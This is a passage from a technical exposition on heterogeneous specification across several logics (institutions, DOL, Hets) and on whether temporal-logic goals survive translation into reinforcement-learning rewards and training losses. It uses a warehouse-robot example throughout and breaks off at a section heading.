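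Mossakowski and Tarlecki distinguish three ways to handle specifications written in several logics. In the first, engineers translate every specification into one universal logic and combine the results there. A common choice is higher-order logic, which can quantify over sets and functions as well as individual things. In the second, they write each part in whatever logic suits it, use that logic's own tools on it, and then assemble the parts in one logic. In the third, called distributed, each specification stays in its own logic, and links define which models of one are compatible with which models of another. This requires no overall specification. Software engineers already work this way when they draw separate diagrams of a program's structure and behaviour in UML, a standard diagram language. However, Mossakowski and Tarlecki found that researchers in formal specification had paid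 the distributed approach little attention.

### Translating and hiding whole specifications

All three arrangements need operations on specifications as well as on single sentences. Mossakowski and Tarlecki define each operation by its effect on the class of models. For example, the union of two specifications with the same signature has exactly the models that satisfy both. Two other operations use a signature morphism φ from Σ to Σ′:

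- *Translating* a Σ-specification gives a Σ′-specification, whose models are all the Σ′-models with reducts that satisfy the original.
- *Hiding* turns a Σ′-specification into a Σ-specification, whose models are the reducts of the original's models.

Hiding a symbol is different from deleting the sentences that contain it. Suppose the planner marks every occupied cell as reserved and never enters a reserved cell:

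□(occupied → reserved)

□(enter → ¬reserved)

Both sentences mention *reserved*, so deleting them would leave no constraint. Hiding *reserved* instead keeps every run that can be given a value for *reserved* at each step without violating either sentence. These are exactly the runs that satisfy □¬(enter ∧ occupied), so hiding preserves the robot's first requirement.

Hiding a symbol can also produce a requirement that the logic cannot express. In LTL, an engineer can use the "at the next step" operator to define a symbol *tick* that is true at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and require the robot to be on the charger whenever *tick* is true. Hiding *tick* leaves the requirement to be on the charger at every even-numbered step, which no LTL formula using only *charge* can express. A module that accepts only such formulas would need a stricter or looser requirement.

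The same operations work between logics, with the model map β of a comorphism replacing the reduct. The models of the translated specification are then all the target models that β sends to models of the original. Mossakowski and Tarlecki note that most of their constructions would work even if the maps between logics did not translate sentences, and that sentences start to matter when someone wants a proof.

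A specification is *consistent* if it has at least one model, and translation can destroy consistency. For example, □◇charge ∧ □◇¬charge requires the robot to return to the charger and leave it again and again. Many infinite runs satisfy this requirement. But the comorphism that copies formulas to finite plans, and repeats each plan's last step forever, turns it into a specification with no models, because the robot would have to be both on and off the charger at the last step. If a translated specification has a model M′, then β(M′) is a model of the original. So under any comorphism, engineers can conclude that the original is consistent if the translated specification is. If the translated specification is inconsistent, they can conclude that the original is too if the translation is conservative, but not in general.

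### One institution made from many

The *Grothendieck institution* combines a collection of linked logics into a single institution. Each of its signatures pairs a logic with a signature of that logic, such as LTL with {enter, occupied, charge}. A morphism from (I, Σ) to (I′, Σ′) consists of a comorphism from I to I′ and a signature morphism σ from Φ(Σ) to Σ′. Together they turn a sentence ψ into σ(α(ψ)) and a model M′ into β(M′|σ).

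The satisfaction condition follows from two conditions that the parts meet. Because I′ is an institution, M′ satisfies σ(α(ψ)) exactly when M′|σ satisfies α(ψ). By the comorphism, this holds exactly when β(M′|σ) satisfies ψ. Theorems about arbitrary institutions therefore apply to the combined one if it meets their extra hypotheses. In 2002, Răzvan Diaconescu published a version of the construction based on institution morphisms, and Mossakowski published one based on comorphisms. The construction underlies the semantics of CafeOBJ, a specification language that combines several logics.

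In the Grothendieck institution, every sentence still belongs to one of the original logics, and only the morphisms connect those logics. An engineer therefore can't write a single formula that contains both ◇charge and a term from the building's ontology.

### An attendant at the charger

Suppose the robot must keep returning to the charger and must never enter an occupied cell, but the building's ontology states that the charger's cell is always staffed. Detecting this apparent conflict requires a third specification that connects "charge" in the rules to "charger cell" in the ontology, because the two are unrelated symbols in different logics.

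| Specification | Logic | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | LTL | □¬(enter ∧ occupied) and □◇charge |
| Building | OWL, a standard ontology language | Every charger cell is a staffed cell |
| Floor | Higher-order logic | How the robot moves, and where it starts |

In the floor specification, *h* is the charger's cell, pos(t) is the robot's cell at step *t*, and ahead(t) is the cell in front of it. Enter(t) means that the robot is moving into the cell ahead, and person(t, c) means that a person is standing in cell *c*. To keep the example short, people are the only obstacles. There are two axioms:

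- If enter(t) is true, then pos(t+1) = ahead(t). Otherwise, pos(t+1) = pos(t).
- pos(0) ≠ h.

The steps have to be exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on, which first-order axioms cannot guarantee and higher-order ones can.

One link turns each floor model into a run, in which *charge* is true at step *t* if pos(t) = h, and *occupied* is true at step *t* if person(t, ahead(t)) is true. Another link turns each floor model into a model of the building, in which *h* is the only charger cell, and a cell is staffed if a person stands in it at every step. A *distributed model* consists of one model of each specification, chosen so that the links turn the floor model into the other two. (In Mossakowski and Tarlecki's definition, a link must turn every model of one specification into a model of the other. The example fits this definition if the links run through two extra specifications that contain vocabulary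 but no axioms.) The collection of specifications is consistent if it has at least one distributed model.

The robot's three specifications can't all be satisfied together. By □◇charge, the robot is on the charger at some step. Let *k* be the first such step. The robot starts elsewhere, so *k* > 0 and the robot is in a different cell at step *k* − 1. By the movement axiom, it must be entering the charger's cell at that step. According to the ontology, a person is standing there. *Enter* and *occupied* are then both true at step *k* − 1, which violates the first requirement.

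Yet each specification is consistent alone, and so is each pair, so a tool that checked them one or two at a time would find no inconsistency. The rules and the floor specification have a joint model in which no people are in the warehouse. The building and the floor specification have a joint model in which the robot never approaches the charger. The rules and the building have no direct link, so any model of one is compatible with any model of the other.

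The conflict also depends on details that are in neither original document. Without the axiom about the starting position, the robot could start on the charger, next to the attendant, and never move. The link to the ontology also has to define what "staffed" means over a whole run, because OWL classes have no time parameter. If it counted a cell as staffed when a person stands there at some step, the robot could charge during the attendant's breaks, and a distributed model would exist.

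*The Distributed Ontology, Modeling, and Specification Language (DOL)* (2017), from the Object Management Group, a standards consortium for the computer industry, describes the same choice. DOLCE is an ontology of very general concepts, written mainly in first-order logic, where one thing can be part of another at a particular time. That relation has three places, but OWL allows only two, so the OWL version, DOLCE Lite, leaves out the time. To relate the two versions, someone must decide whether "part of" in DOLCE Lite means at all times, at some time, or at a fixed time such as now. DOL can express each option, and suitable tools could then test it against the axioms of the full version.

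### When can the parts be assembled?

In the charger example, a single specification in higher-order logic can replace the distributed one because the floor specification already describes everything that the rules and building specifications refer to. An engineer can translate those two specifications along their links and add the results to the floor specification. The models of the combined specification are exactly the floor models that belong to some distributed model, so if a prover derives a contradiction from it, no distributed model exists.

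Often no such specification exists. The *colimit* is a general method for assembling specifications, which places them side by side and merges whatever the links identify. Within many familiar logics, the models of the colimit correspond one to one with the distributed models. When the specifications use different logics, the theorems that guarantee this correspondence usually require something close to a single maximal logic, in which every other logic can be represented in a unique way. Mossakowski and Tarlecki point out that Hets, the tool for specifications in several logics, has no such logic. Many of its logics can be translated into the higher-order logic of the proof assistant Isabelle, but typically in more than one way. Someone has to choose a translation, and different choices may produce different assembled specifications.

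A weaker condition is enough for proofs, namely that every compatible family of models comes from at least one model of the assembled specification. A conclusion then follows from the distributed specification exactly when its translation follows from the assembled one, so a prover for the assembled logic can be used for all the proofs. Mossakowski and Tarlecki expect that without this condition, people will have to handle each link between logics separately.

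### DOL and Hets

DOL is a language for writing such arrangements. It leaves the specifications in their own languages and adds ways to import, unite, translate, hide and link them. *Generic Ontology Design Patterns* (2020) therefore calls it a meta-language, and warns that uniting two OWL ontologies can produce something that is no longer in OWL. One of OMG's examples shows how this can happen. The relation "proper part of" is asymmetric, since nothing is a proper part of its own proper part, and transitive, since a part of a part is a part. OWL can express either property, but not both for the same relation. In the example, an OWL ontology defines the relation as asymmetric, DOL translates the ontology into the more expressive language Common Logic, and an axiom there adds transitivity.

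OMG's main example of a consistency claim is a set of five UML diagrams of a cash machine. One diagram limits PIN attempts to three, while another describes the machine's states and counts the attempts. If the second diagram let the count reach four, the two would conflict. A DOL file links four of the diagrams into a network and makes two claims for tools to check. The first, marked "%consistent", is that the network is consistent. The second is that the network entails the fifth diagram, which shows the bank rejecting one PIN and accepting the next.

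A translation between logics conforms to DOL only if it is presented as an institution morphism or comorphism. This excludes translations that merely rewrite text, but the standard doesn't require a machine-checked proof of the satisfaction condition. It doesn't cover methods for discovering links, so the engineer has to supply links like those between the floor and the ontology. It also doesn't cover logics in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. A rule base that treats whatever it cannot derive as false uses such a logic, because a new camera report can overturn "the cell is free". DOL does offer an operation that closes a specification under this kind of assumption.

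Hets is the main software for DOL. It parses specifications, checks that their symbols and types fit together, and builds a *development graph* with specifications as nodes and the links between them as edges. It then breaks large proof tasks into smaller ones and sends them to external provers. Its project page lists propositional, first-order and higher-order logics, OWL, Common Logic, several languages for reactive systems, and the programming language Haskell. The provers include minisat for propositional logic, Vampire for first-order logic, and Isabelle. LTL is not listed under its own name, so an engineer would have to encode the robot's rules in another logic or add LTL to Hets.

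*Proof Support for Common Logic* describes a substantial application of this design, in which Hets gained the first theorem-proving support for the full Common Logic language by translating it into logics that already had provers. The extension can also verify relationships between whole Common Logic theories. According to OMG, one public repository held more than 150 Common Logic ontologies by the end of 2011.

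These proofs depend on the translations, most of which are Haskell code inside Hets. Even with a proof on paper that the maps form a comorphism, a bug in the code could produce a wrong formula. The LATIN project addressed this problem by representing logics and translations in LF, a framework in which software can check a translation's correctness. According to the project page, Hets can read new logics defined in LF, but support for translations defined the same way is planned for the near future.

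*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025), by Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, provides machine-checked proofs for a more specialised combination of logics. It combines two *dynamic logics*, which are logics for stating what is true after a program runs, by adding basic statements about pairs of states, one from each logic. For the robot, one logic might describe the planning program and the other the motion of the wheels, with an added statement that the commanded speed equals the actual speed. The added statements have the same role as the floor specification in the charger example. The researchers proved in Isabelle that the combination is itself a dynamic logic, so their method can combine it with a third. Hets covers a far wider variety of logics but has no comparable proof for the whole collection.

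OMG published version 1.0 of DOL in March 2018, and its page for the *Distributed Ontology, Model, and Specification Language* (2018) lists no later formal version. Hets is free software. In July 2024 it was available through a web interface, a Docker container and Linux packages. *Hets API* (Gehrke, 2023) documents an interface for Python programs.

### Wiring diagrams for neural-symbolic systems

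Mossakowski also used DOL and Hets to encode van Bekkum and colleagues' design patterns for hybrid systems as labelled graphs. The labels come from a class hierarchy in which "Model" means anything that a system trains or applies, rather than a model in the logician's sense. The subclasses of "Model" include "Statistical Model", such as a neural network, and "Semantic Model", such as a knowledge base.

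A *refinement* maps the nodes of one pattern to the nodes of another. It must preserve arrows, and each label must stay the same or become more specific. Hets combines patterns by colimit and gives each merged node the most general class that falls under all its old labels.

Mossakowski's example starts with a pattern consisting of a single "Model" node. One refinement adds training from symbols, and another makes the node a "Semantic Model" that a deduction step uses. Combining the two refinements gives a system that trains a semantic model and then reasons with it. The merged node is labelled "Semantic Model" because that class is a subclass of "Model".

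A combination that would make one node both statistical and semantic fails until someone adds a class called "Hybrid Model" below those two classes. Mossakowski expects such a class to be useful for logical neural networks, which have features of both. Adding the class does not change the proposed system, so a failed combination may reveal a design error or only a gap in the hierarchy.

Mossakowski used the method to encode all of van Bekkum and colleagues' examples in a public library, although one needed a new class for embeddings, the lists of numbers networks use to represent things. But the patterns describe only the wiring. The robot's graph would be identical if the camera network had learned to detect orange vests instead of people, or if someone had swapped the wires for *occupied* and *free*.

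Mossakowski sketches two ways of adding more content. The simpler one is to state axioms about the labels. For example, one axiom could require everything that comes out of training to be statistical, and another could forbid anything from being both statistical and semantic. An OWL reasoner could then reject any pattern that trains a semantic model, including Mossakowski's own example of a combination. Mossakowski calls the second axiom debatable because of hybrids. The more ambitious way, which the paper leaves to future work, is to add the missing signatures and data dimensions. Engineers could then write axioms about what each component does, in a logic for verifying neuro-symbolic programs.

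### Adding constraints to an architecture

A more recent working paper, *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026), does attach constraints to diagrams of this general kind. It compares designs for general-purpose agents and describes an architecture in three layers: the typed connections between components, the operations on stored knowledge, and the constraints that an implementation must satisfy.

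The second layer can distinguish systems whose components are connected in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, two doctors both observe, decide, treat and evaluate. When a treatment starts to fail, the first can conclude that one disease is really two, while the second can only lower the estimated success rate of the treatment. The second doctor will do badly when a new disease with familiar symptoms appears, and a diagram of the four steps wouldn't show why.

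In the third layer, a constraint applies a condition to some part of the architecture, called its scope. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the condition might be that the estimated value of a situation agrees with the next reward plus the estimated value of what follows. An agent is an *admissible* implementation of an architecture if it satisfies all the constraints.

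A translation F from architecture A to architecture B makes it possible to reinterpret any implementation of B as an implementation of A. To find out what a component of A does, one looks up the corresponding component of B. The reinterpreted agent might violate A's constraints, however, because the definition of F doesn't require it to preserve them. De los Riscos and colleagues call F "admissibility-preserving" if every admissible agent of B is also admissible when reinterpreted as an agent of A. They note that this holds whenever F meets the following condition for each constraint ρ of A:

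if the B-agent satisfies F(ρ), then the reinterpreted agent satisfies ρ.

This is the half of the satisfaction condition in institution theory that corresponds to one-way safety. An institution must meet the full condition for every change of signature, but here an architecture translation can fail even this half. For example, F could turn the robot's ban on entering occupied cells into a condition that every agent satisfies. F would still be a legitimate translation, but the robot could break the original rule.

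The paper deliberately leaves open what language the constraints are written in. One section, which De los Riscos and colleagues mark as deprecated and plan to reformulate, uses institutions to attach theorems to particular agents. An agent's *certificate* consists of a theorem, a signature morphism that connects the theorem's symbols with parts of the agent, and evidence that the agent satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. The paper lists machine-checked proofs, computable checks and written mathematical arguments as examples of evidence. For the robot, a suitable theorem might be that a planner never causes a collision if it avoids every cell marked as occupied and the marks are correct. The hypothesis that the marks are correct also depends on whether the camera network recognises the people in the warehouse.

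## Does a logical goal survive being turned into a reward?

The warehouse robot's motor policy is a network trained by *reinforcement learning*. After each step, the robot receives a number called a *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the robot collects more of it. To train a network on □◇charge or □¬(enter ∧ occupied), engineers must therefore turn the formula into a rule for assigning rewards. A comorphism cannot do this, because runs don't satisfy or violate a reward. The usual test of such a rule is whether the policies that receive the most reward are also the ones most likely to satisfy the formula.

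### Policies, rewards and reward machines

The standard setting for reinforcement learning is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has three parts:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state
- a finite set of actions
- for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state

These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy takes the history of the run so far and gives a probability for each action. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current state. The MDP and the policy together determine the probability that a run satisfies a formula, and the best policy for a formula is one that maximizes this probability. The learner is given the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, so it can only try actions, in a simulator or on the real floor, and observe the results.

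An infinite run earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. There are two common ways to combine them into one score:

- The *discounted sum* is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.
- The *limit average* is the value that the average reward per step approaches as the run gets longer. (If the average never settles, the definition takes its lower limit.)

A policy's score is the expected score of its runs. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A *reward machine* adds memory through a finite-state device that changes state as the run proceeds, and the reward for a step can depend on the device's state. For example, a reward machine could reward a delivery only if the robot has charged since the previous delivery.

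*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines when such a translation is *optimality-preserving*. The translation is a computable function that takes the states, actions, starting state, labelling function and formula, and returns a reward specification. It preserves optimality if, for all transition probabilities, every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the formula.

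The definition is hard to meet because the transition probabilities are not among the inputs. The same reward therefore has to work whether the warehouse lift breaks down once a year or once an hour. An engineer who knew the probabilities could compute the best policy directly and would have little need for learning.

### Why discounting fails

Suppose a robot's goal is ◇charge, which means reaching the charger at least once. The robot gets a reward of 1 on arrival, and the discount factor is 0.9, so arriving at step *k* is worth 0.9ᵏ. It can choose between two routes. The first is a steep ramp, which gets it to the charger at the first step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it stuck for good. The second leads to a queue, where the charger becomes free with probability 0.01 at each step, so the robot is certain to reach it eventually.

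| Route | Probability of ever charging | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Queue | 1 | 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.9² + … ≈ 0.083 |

The ramp yields more than five times as much reward as the queue, although it fails half the time. Raising the discount factor γ above about 0.9899 would correct this case by making the queue yield more. But if the charger becomes free with probability 0.001 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.9990. It approaches 1 as the probability shrinks, so no fixed γ below 1 is high enough for every warehouse.

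Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward preserves optimality for reachability goals like ◇charge, even if the reward can depend on the entire history of the run. Their proof uses two routes like these with adjustable probabilities. Suppose first that the ramp always works and the charger in the queue never becomes free. Then only the ramp reaches the charger, so an optimality-preserving reward must give the ramp's run a total that is higher by some ε > 0 than that of the run that waits forever. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step *t* are together worth at most half of ε.

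If the charger instead becomes free so rarely that the robot is almost certainly still waiting at step *t*, and the ramp fails very occasionally, the ramp still earns more reward. Up to step *t*, queueing earns almost exactly what waiting forever earned, and any reward after step *t* is worth too little to make up the difference. But queueing is now the better policy, because the robot is certain to reach the charger.

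A modified version of the proof covers safety requirements such as □¬(enter ∧ occupied). Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and ends the run, again with γ = 0.9. A policy that has a 0.1 probability of colliding at the first step and is safe from then on has an expected discounted penalty of 0.09. Another policy, with a 0.01 probability of colliding at every step forever, scores better because its expected discounted penalty is only 0.083, even though it is certain to collide eventually.

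Alur and colleagues also consider translations that change the MDP as well as the reward, provided that a program can simulate the new MDP without knowing the original transition probabilities. One existing method adds a final state that the run can never leave. For □◇charge, each visit to the charger sends the run to the final state with a small probability, 1 − λ. A robot that keeps returning to the charger is certain to reach that state eventually, while a robot that charges only a few times probably never will. If λ is close enough to 1, the policies most likely to reach the final state are also the most likely to satisfy the formula. But how close λ must be depends on the transition probabilities, and a similar method with two discount factors has the same drawback. In practice, people set the parameter to a large default value. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient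 Decision Policies with Guarantees*, also objects that it is unclear how to choose the parameters on which earlier methods' optimality guarantees depend.

### What limit averages can express

With a limit average, late rewards count as much as early ones. Alur and colleagues show that this is enough for reachability and safety goals. For ◇charge, a reward machine with two states gives a reward of 0 until the robot first charges and 1 at every step after that. Even if the robot first charges after a million steps, the average approaches 1. A policy's score therefore equals its probability of ever charging, which is 0.5 for the ramp and 1 for the queue. For □¬(enter ∧ occupied), the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

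The requirement □◇charge, that the robot charge infinitely often, is harder to turn into a reward. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step on the charger. A robot that charges at every hundredth step averages 0.01 per step. A robot that breaks down at the start with probability 0.5, and otherwise charges at every second step, averages 0.25. The second robot gets a higher average reward, although only the first is certain to satisfy the requirement.

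Alur and colleagues proved that the problem affects every *abstract* reward machine, which takes only the labels as input (here, whether *charge* is true) and not the underlying states. Such a machine has finitely many states, so it eventually repeats a cycle of states whether the robot charges at every step or never charges. To preserve optimality, the always-charging cycles must give a higher average reward than the never-charging cycles, by at least some fixed amount ε.

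A warehouse could offer the robot two options. In the first, the robot charges infinitely often, but extremely rarely. The machine spends nearly all its time on a never-charging cycle, so the average reward exceeds that cycle's average by less than ε/2. In the second, with probability just below 1, the robot charges at every step, and otherwise it breaks down at once. The second option earns more reward, but the first is better for □◇charge.

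This proof fixes the machine first, then constructs a warehouse where charging is too rare for that machine. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for one particular warehouse, using that warehouse's list of states, could avoid the problem. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) answered this question in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*.

### A reward machine for every ω-regular goal

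The *ω-regular* goals are those that a finite automaton can recognise by processing an infinite run step by step. They include every goal LTL can express and some it can't, such as being on the charger at every even-numbered step.

Le and colleagues first show that the reward needs memory. In their example, a car can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station and back, and the goal is to visit the station exactly once. Every successful run ends with the car staying put forever, so its limit-average reward is the reward for staying put. A car that never visits the station gets the same average, so no memoryless reward function can distinguish the two, even if the engineer knows all the transition probabilities. A reward machine can distinguish them by tracking whether the car has made zero, one, or more visits.

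Their main theorem is that every ω-regular goal has an optimality-preserving translation to a limit-average reward machine. The construction starts with an automaton for the goal and pairs each of its states with each state of the MDP. The next step is to find the combined system's *end components*, which are sets of states and actions within which the robot can remain forever and can get from any state to any other. The states and actions that recur forever in a run form an end component with probability 1. Achieving the goal therefore means reaching a suitable end component and behaving properly there.

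A reward of 1 for every step inside a suitable component would also reward behavior that violates the goal. Suppose the robot can stand in a corridor or drive to the charger and back. The corridor and the charger together form a suitable component for □◇charge, but a robot that stood in the corridor forever would receive 1 at every step without ever charging. Le and colleagues therefore use smaller components that prescribe exactly one action in each state, such as "from the corridor, drive to the charger; from the charger, drive back". The machine gives a reward of 1 at each step as long as the robot takes the prescribed actions, and the rewards stop if it departs from them.

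The end components depend on which transitions are possible, and the learner doesn't know this in advance. The machine therefore keeps a list of the transitions that have occurred so far and prescribes actions from it. When a new transition occurs, the machine adds it to the list and gives a robot that has lost its rewards another chance to earn them. Since the number of transitions is finite, the list eventually stops growing.

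The machine can be enormous because it needs a different state for every possible list. With only ten MDP states and four actions, there are 400 conceivable transitions and so up to 2⁴⁰⁰ lists, before counting the automaton's states. If an engineer knows which transitions are possible, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough, even if the transition probabilities are unknown.

The theorem guarantees less than a comorphism does. A policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of achieving the goal, and the highest achievable values of the two are equal. Any policy that maximizes the reward is therefore also best for the formula, but the reward can rank other policies incorrectly. Suppose two routes lead from a junction to the charger and the robot alternates between them forever. It satisfies □◇charge with certainty, but its average reward is 0 because it departs from the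 prescribed action at the junction on every second trip. A policy that follows the prescribed loop but fails half the time at the start would earn 0.5, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula.

### Is nearly optimal good enough?

Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward should also be nearly optimal for the logical formula. Alur and colleagues call a translation from formula to reward *robust* if, for every tolerance ε, there is a tolerance ε′ such that any policy within ε′ of the best reward is within ε of the best probability of satisfying the formula.

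The translation by Le and colleagues is robust, and ε′ can equal ε. Suppose the best policy satisfies □◇charge with probability 0.95, and training finds a policy with an average reward of 0.94. A policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying □◇charge, so this policy satisfies it with probability at least 0.94.

Alur and colleagues proved that safety requirements have no robust translation into discounted rewards, even if the translation may change the MDP (as long as each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the old one). This is because the best policy for a safety requirement can depend on arbitrarily small probabilities. Suppose a robot can wait in an aisle or dash across a busy junction. If waiting is safe and dashing always ends in a collision, the robot should wait. But suppose a passing forklift hits the waiting robot with probability one in a million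 at each step, and a dash succeeds with probability one in a million. Waiting forever is then certain to end in a collision, so the robot should dash.

With discounted rewards, by contrast, the best policy for very slightly changed transition probabilities is still nearly best for the original ones. A robust translation into discounted rewards would give the safety requirement this same stability, which it doesn't have, so no such translation exists. The theorem doesn't apply to limit-average rewards, because they are as sensitive to tiny probabilities as the requirements are. The translation is then faithful, but the same sensitivity makes the reward hard to learn from.

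### How much a learner has to know

For discounted rewards, some algorithms find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, and engineers can calculate in advance how many samples these algorithms need from only the size of the MDP and the desired accuracy and confidence. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety requirements.

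Two parking bays illustrate their proof. One is safe, and in the other a forklift hits the robot with probability δ at each step. If δ is one in a billion, a learner that tries each bay for a million steps will almost certainly see no collisions, so it cannot tell the bays apart. But a robot that stays in the unsafe bay forever is certain to be hit eventually. For any number of samples an engineer chooses in advance, some δ is too small for the learner to detect reliably.

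A learner can do better if it knows a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) study tasks such as repeatedly servicing several places while returning to the charger infinitely often with at least a given probability. Their algorithm needs roughly 1/*p* + *B*/ε² samples for each state-action pair, where *p* is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities, *B* bounds the expected time before the run settles into its long-term behaviour, and ε is the tolerance.

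They also prove that the dependence on *p* is unavoidable. In a warehouse version of their example, one route leads to a working charger with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. Another leads to a faulty charger that the robot can keep trying, and each attempt works with probability β. The robot should take the first route if β is 0, but the second if β is positive, however small, because that route then satisfies □◇charge with certainty. A learner needs about 1/β attempts to distinguish the two cases. Engineers may be able to look up the smallest probability in a simulator, but nobody knows the probability of the rarest fault in a real warehouse.

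Without such knowledge, a learner can still succeed in the limit. Le and colleagues gave the first algorithm with this guarantee for all ω-regular goals. It translates the goal into a limit-average reward and solves a series of discounted problems, with discount factor γ = 1 − 1/*k* in round *k* and a tolerance that shrinks each round. With probability 1, every policy it produces after some round is optimal for the limit average, but the learner can't detect when it has reached that round.

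*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't use rewards. In stage *k*, the algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, which is true once *k* is large enough, and aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best. A finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless policies that don't randomise, so there is a gap between the best of them and the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, any such policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best is optimal. The chance of failure also halves at each stage, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

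Palasamudram and colleagues describe their guarantee as stronger than the earlier one, although Le and colleagues' theorem about limit averages already guaranteed that every policy would be optimal from some point on. They add a formula that links this point to properties of the MDP. For an MDP with ten states, four actions and probabilities in whole percentages, the guaranteed gap in the worst case is only about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, which the tolerance would not reach until around stage 630. The algorithm did far better on nine standard benchmarks, where the learned policy reached its final quality at stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark, it found the right policy long before it could show that the policy was right, because its upper and lower bounds on the probability of success only began to converge at around stage 16.

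Both of these algorithms rely on estimates of the transition probabilities. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) avoids them by using a version of Q-learning, which stores one estimated value for each pair of state and action. With 1,000 states and five actions, it stores 5,000 values, while a table of transition probabilities could have five million entries. The usual proof that Q-learning converges depends on discounting. Chang and Bansal replace the discount factor in the proof with the expected time until the run ends, which the learner doesn't need to know. On standard benchmarks, their faster variant needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the previous best method.

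The proof assumes that the robot can't postpone the end of the run forever by staying in some end component. Merging each end component into a single state brings any MDP into this form, but a learner would first have to find the components. The faulty charger shows how many samples that can take.

### Comparing whole rankings of policies

Most of these results concern only the best policies. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective. Under this test, one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can reproduce every ranking of policies that the other can produce. They chose rankings because training often stops before it finds the best policy, and a reward that ranks mediocre policies correctly guides training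 better.

No formalism is clearly best by this test. LTL, limit-average rewards, discounted reward machines and two other formalisms can each express a task that none of the other four can. Some formalisms can express everything on the list, for example by allowing any ranking of policies, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

This doesn't contradict Le and colleagues, whose reward machines use limit averages and only have to make the right policies optimal. Subramani and colleagues consider only memoryless policies, which excludes some useful behaviour. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, an errand succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a collision, and the robot may collide with probability at most 0.1. The best policy is to choose once, at the start, either to run the errand, with probability 0.2, or to stay put forever.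 A memoryless policy can't do this, because with any fixed nonzero chance of leaving at each step, the robot is certain to leave eventually.

### The labels behind the reward

All the translations above take the labelling function as given. For example, the theorem of Le and colleagues guarantees that the best policies for the reward are those most likely to produce a run whose labels satisfy the formula. If the labels come from the camera network that learned to detect orange vests, the robot can earn the maximum reward for □¬(enter ∧ occupied) and still drive into the visitor in the grey coat.

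Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, name accurate labelling functions as one of two main challenges in learning from logical specifications. Their system, AutoSpec, can adjust labels when training goes badly. In one example, a robot must pass through a middle region on its way to a goal, but the region includes a trap it can never escape. AutoSpec examines the recorded runs and removes the trap from the region. Each of its changes is one-way safe, but only according to the old labels. When recorded runs end in failure, AutoSpec can shrink the set of states that count as safe, but if the old labels never register a collision with the visitor in grey, no failure appears in the records.

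## Does a logical constraint survive being turned into a training loss?

Engineers usually train a camera network on examples rather than rewards. Each example pairs an image with the correct answer, and a *loss function* measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one. The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. To train the network on a constraint as well, engineers need a loss that measures how badly the network violates the constraint.

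A formula's truth value can't serve as a training loss because a tiny change in the network's weights almost always leaves that value the same, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the weights. A *differentiable logic* replaces true and false with a range of numbers, and each connective with arithmetic. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines several such systems in one common language. Most are fuzzy logics, which logicians studied long before anyone trained networks with them. Machine-learning researchers designed another, DL2, which assigns each formula a penalty.

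| System | Scale | a and b | a or b | not a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a |
| Product | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | a × b | a + b − a × b | 1 − a |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a |
| DL2 | 0 (true) upwards (worse) | a + b | a × b | no rule |

Suppose engineers train the robot's motor policy on recordings of careful drivers. At some step, the policy gives *enter* the value 0.8 and the camera network gives *occupied* the value 0.7. The constraint ¬(enter ∧ occupied) then has the value 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 in Gödel logic and 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 in product logic. The loss can be 1 minus this value, and training pushes the loss towards 0.

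DL2 builds constraints from numerical comparisons, and the penalty for "a ≤ b" is how much a exceeds b. It has no rule for "not", so an engineer has to rewrite the constraint without negation, for example as "speed ≤ 0 or occupancy ≤ 0.1". At a speed of 0.5 and an occupancy of 0.7, the penalty is the product of the two excesses, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The engineer has to choose the threshold of 0.1 because it isn't in the original formula.

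### No "and" has every desirable property

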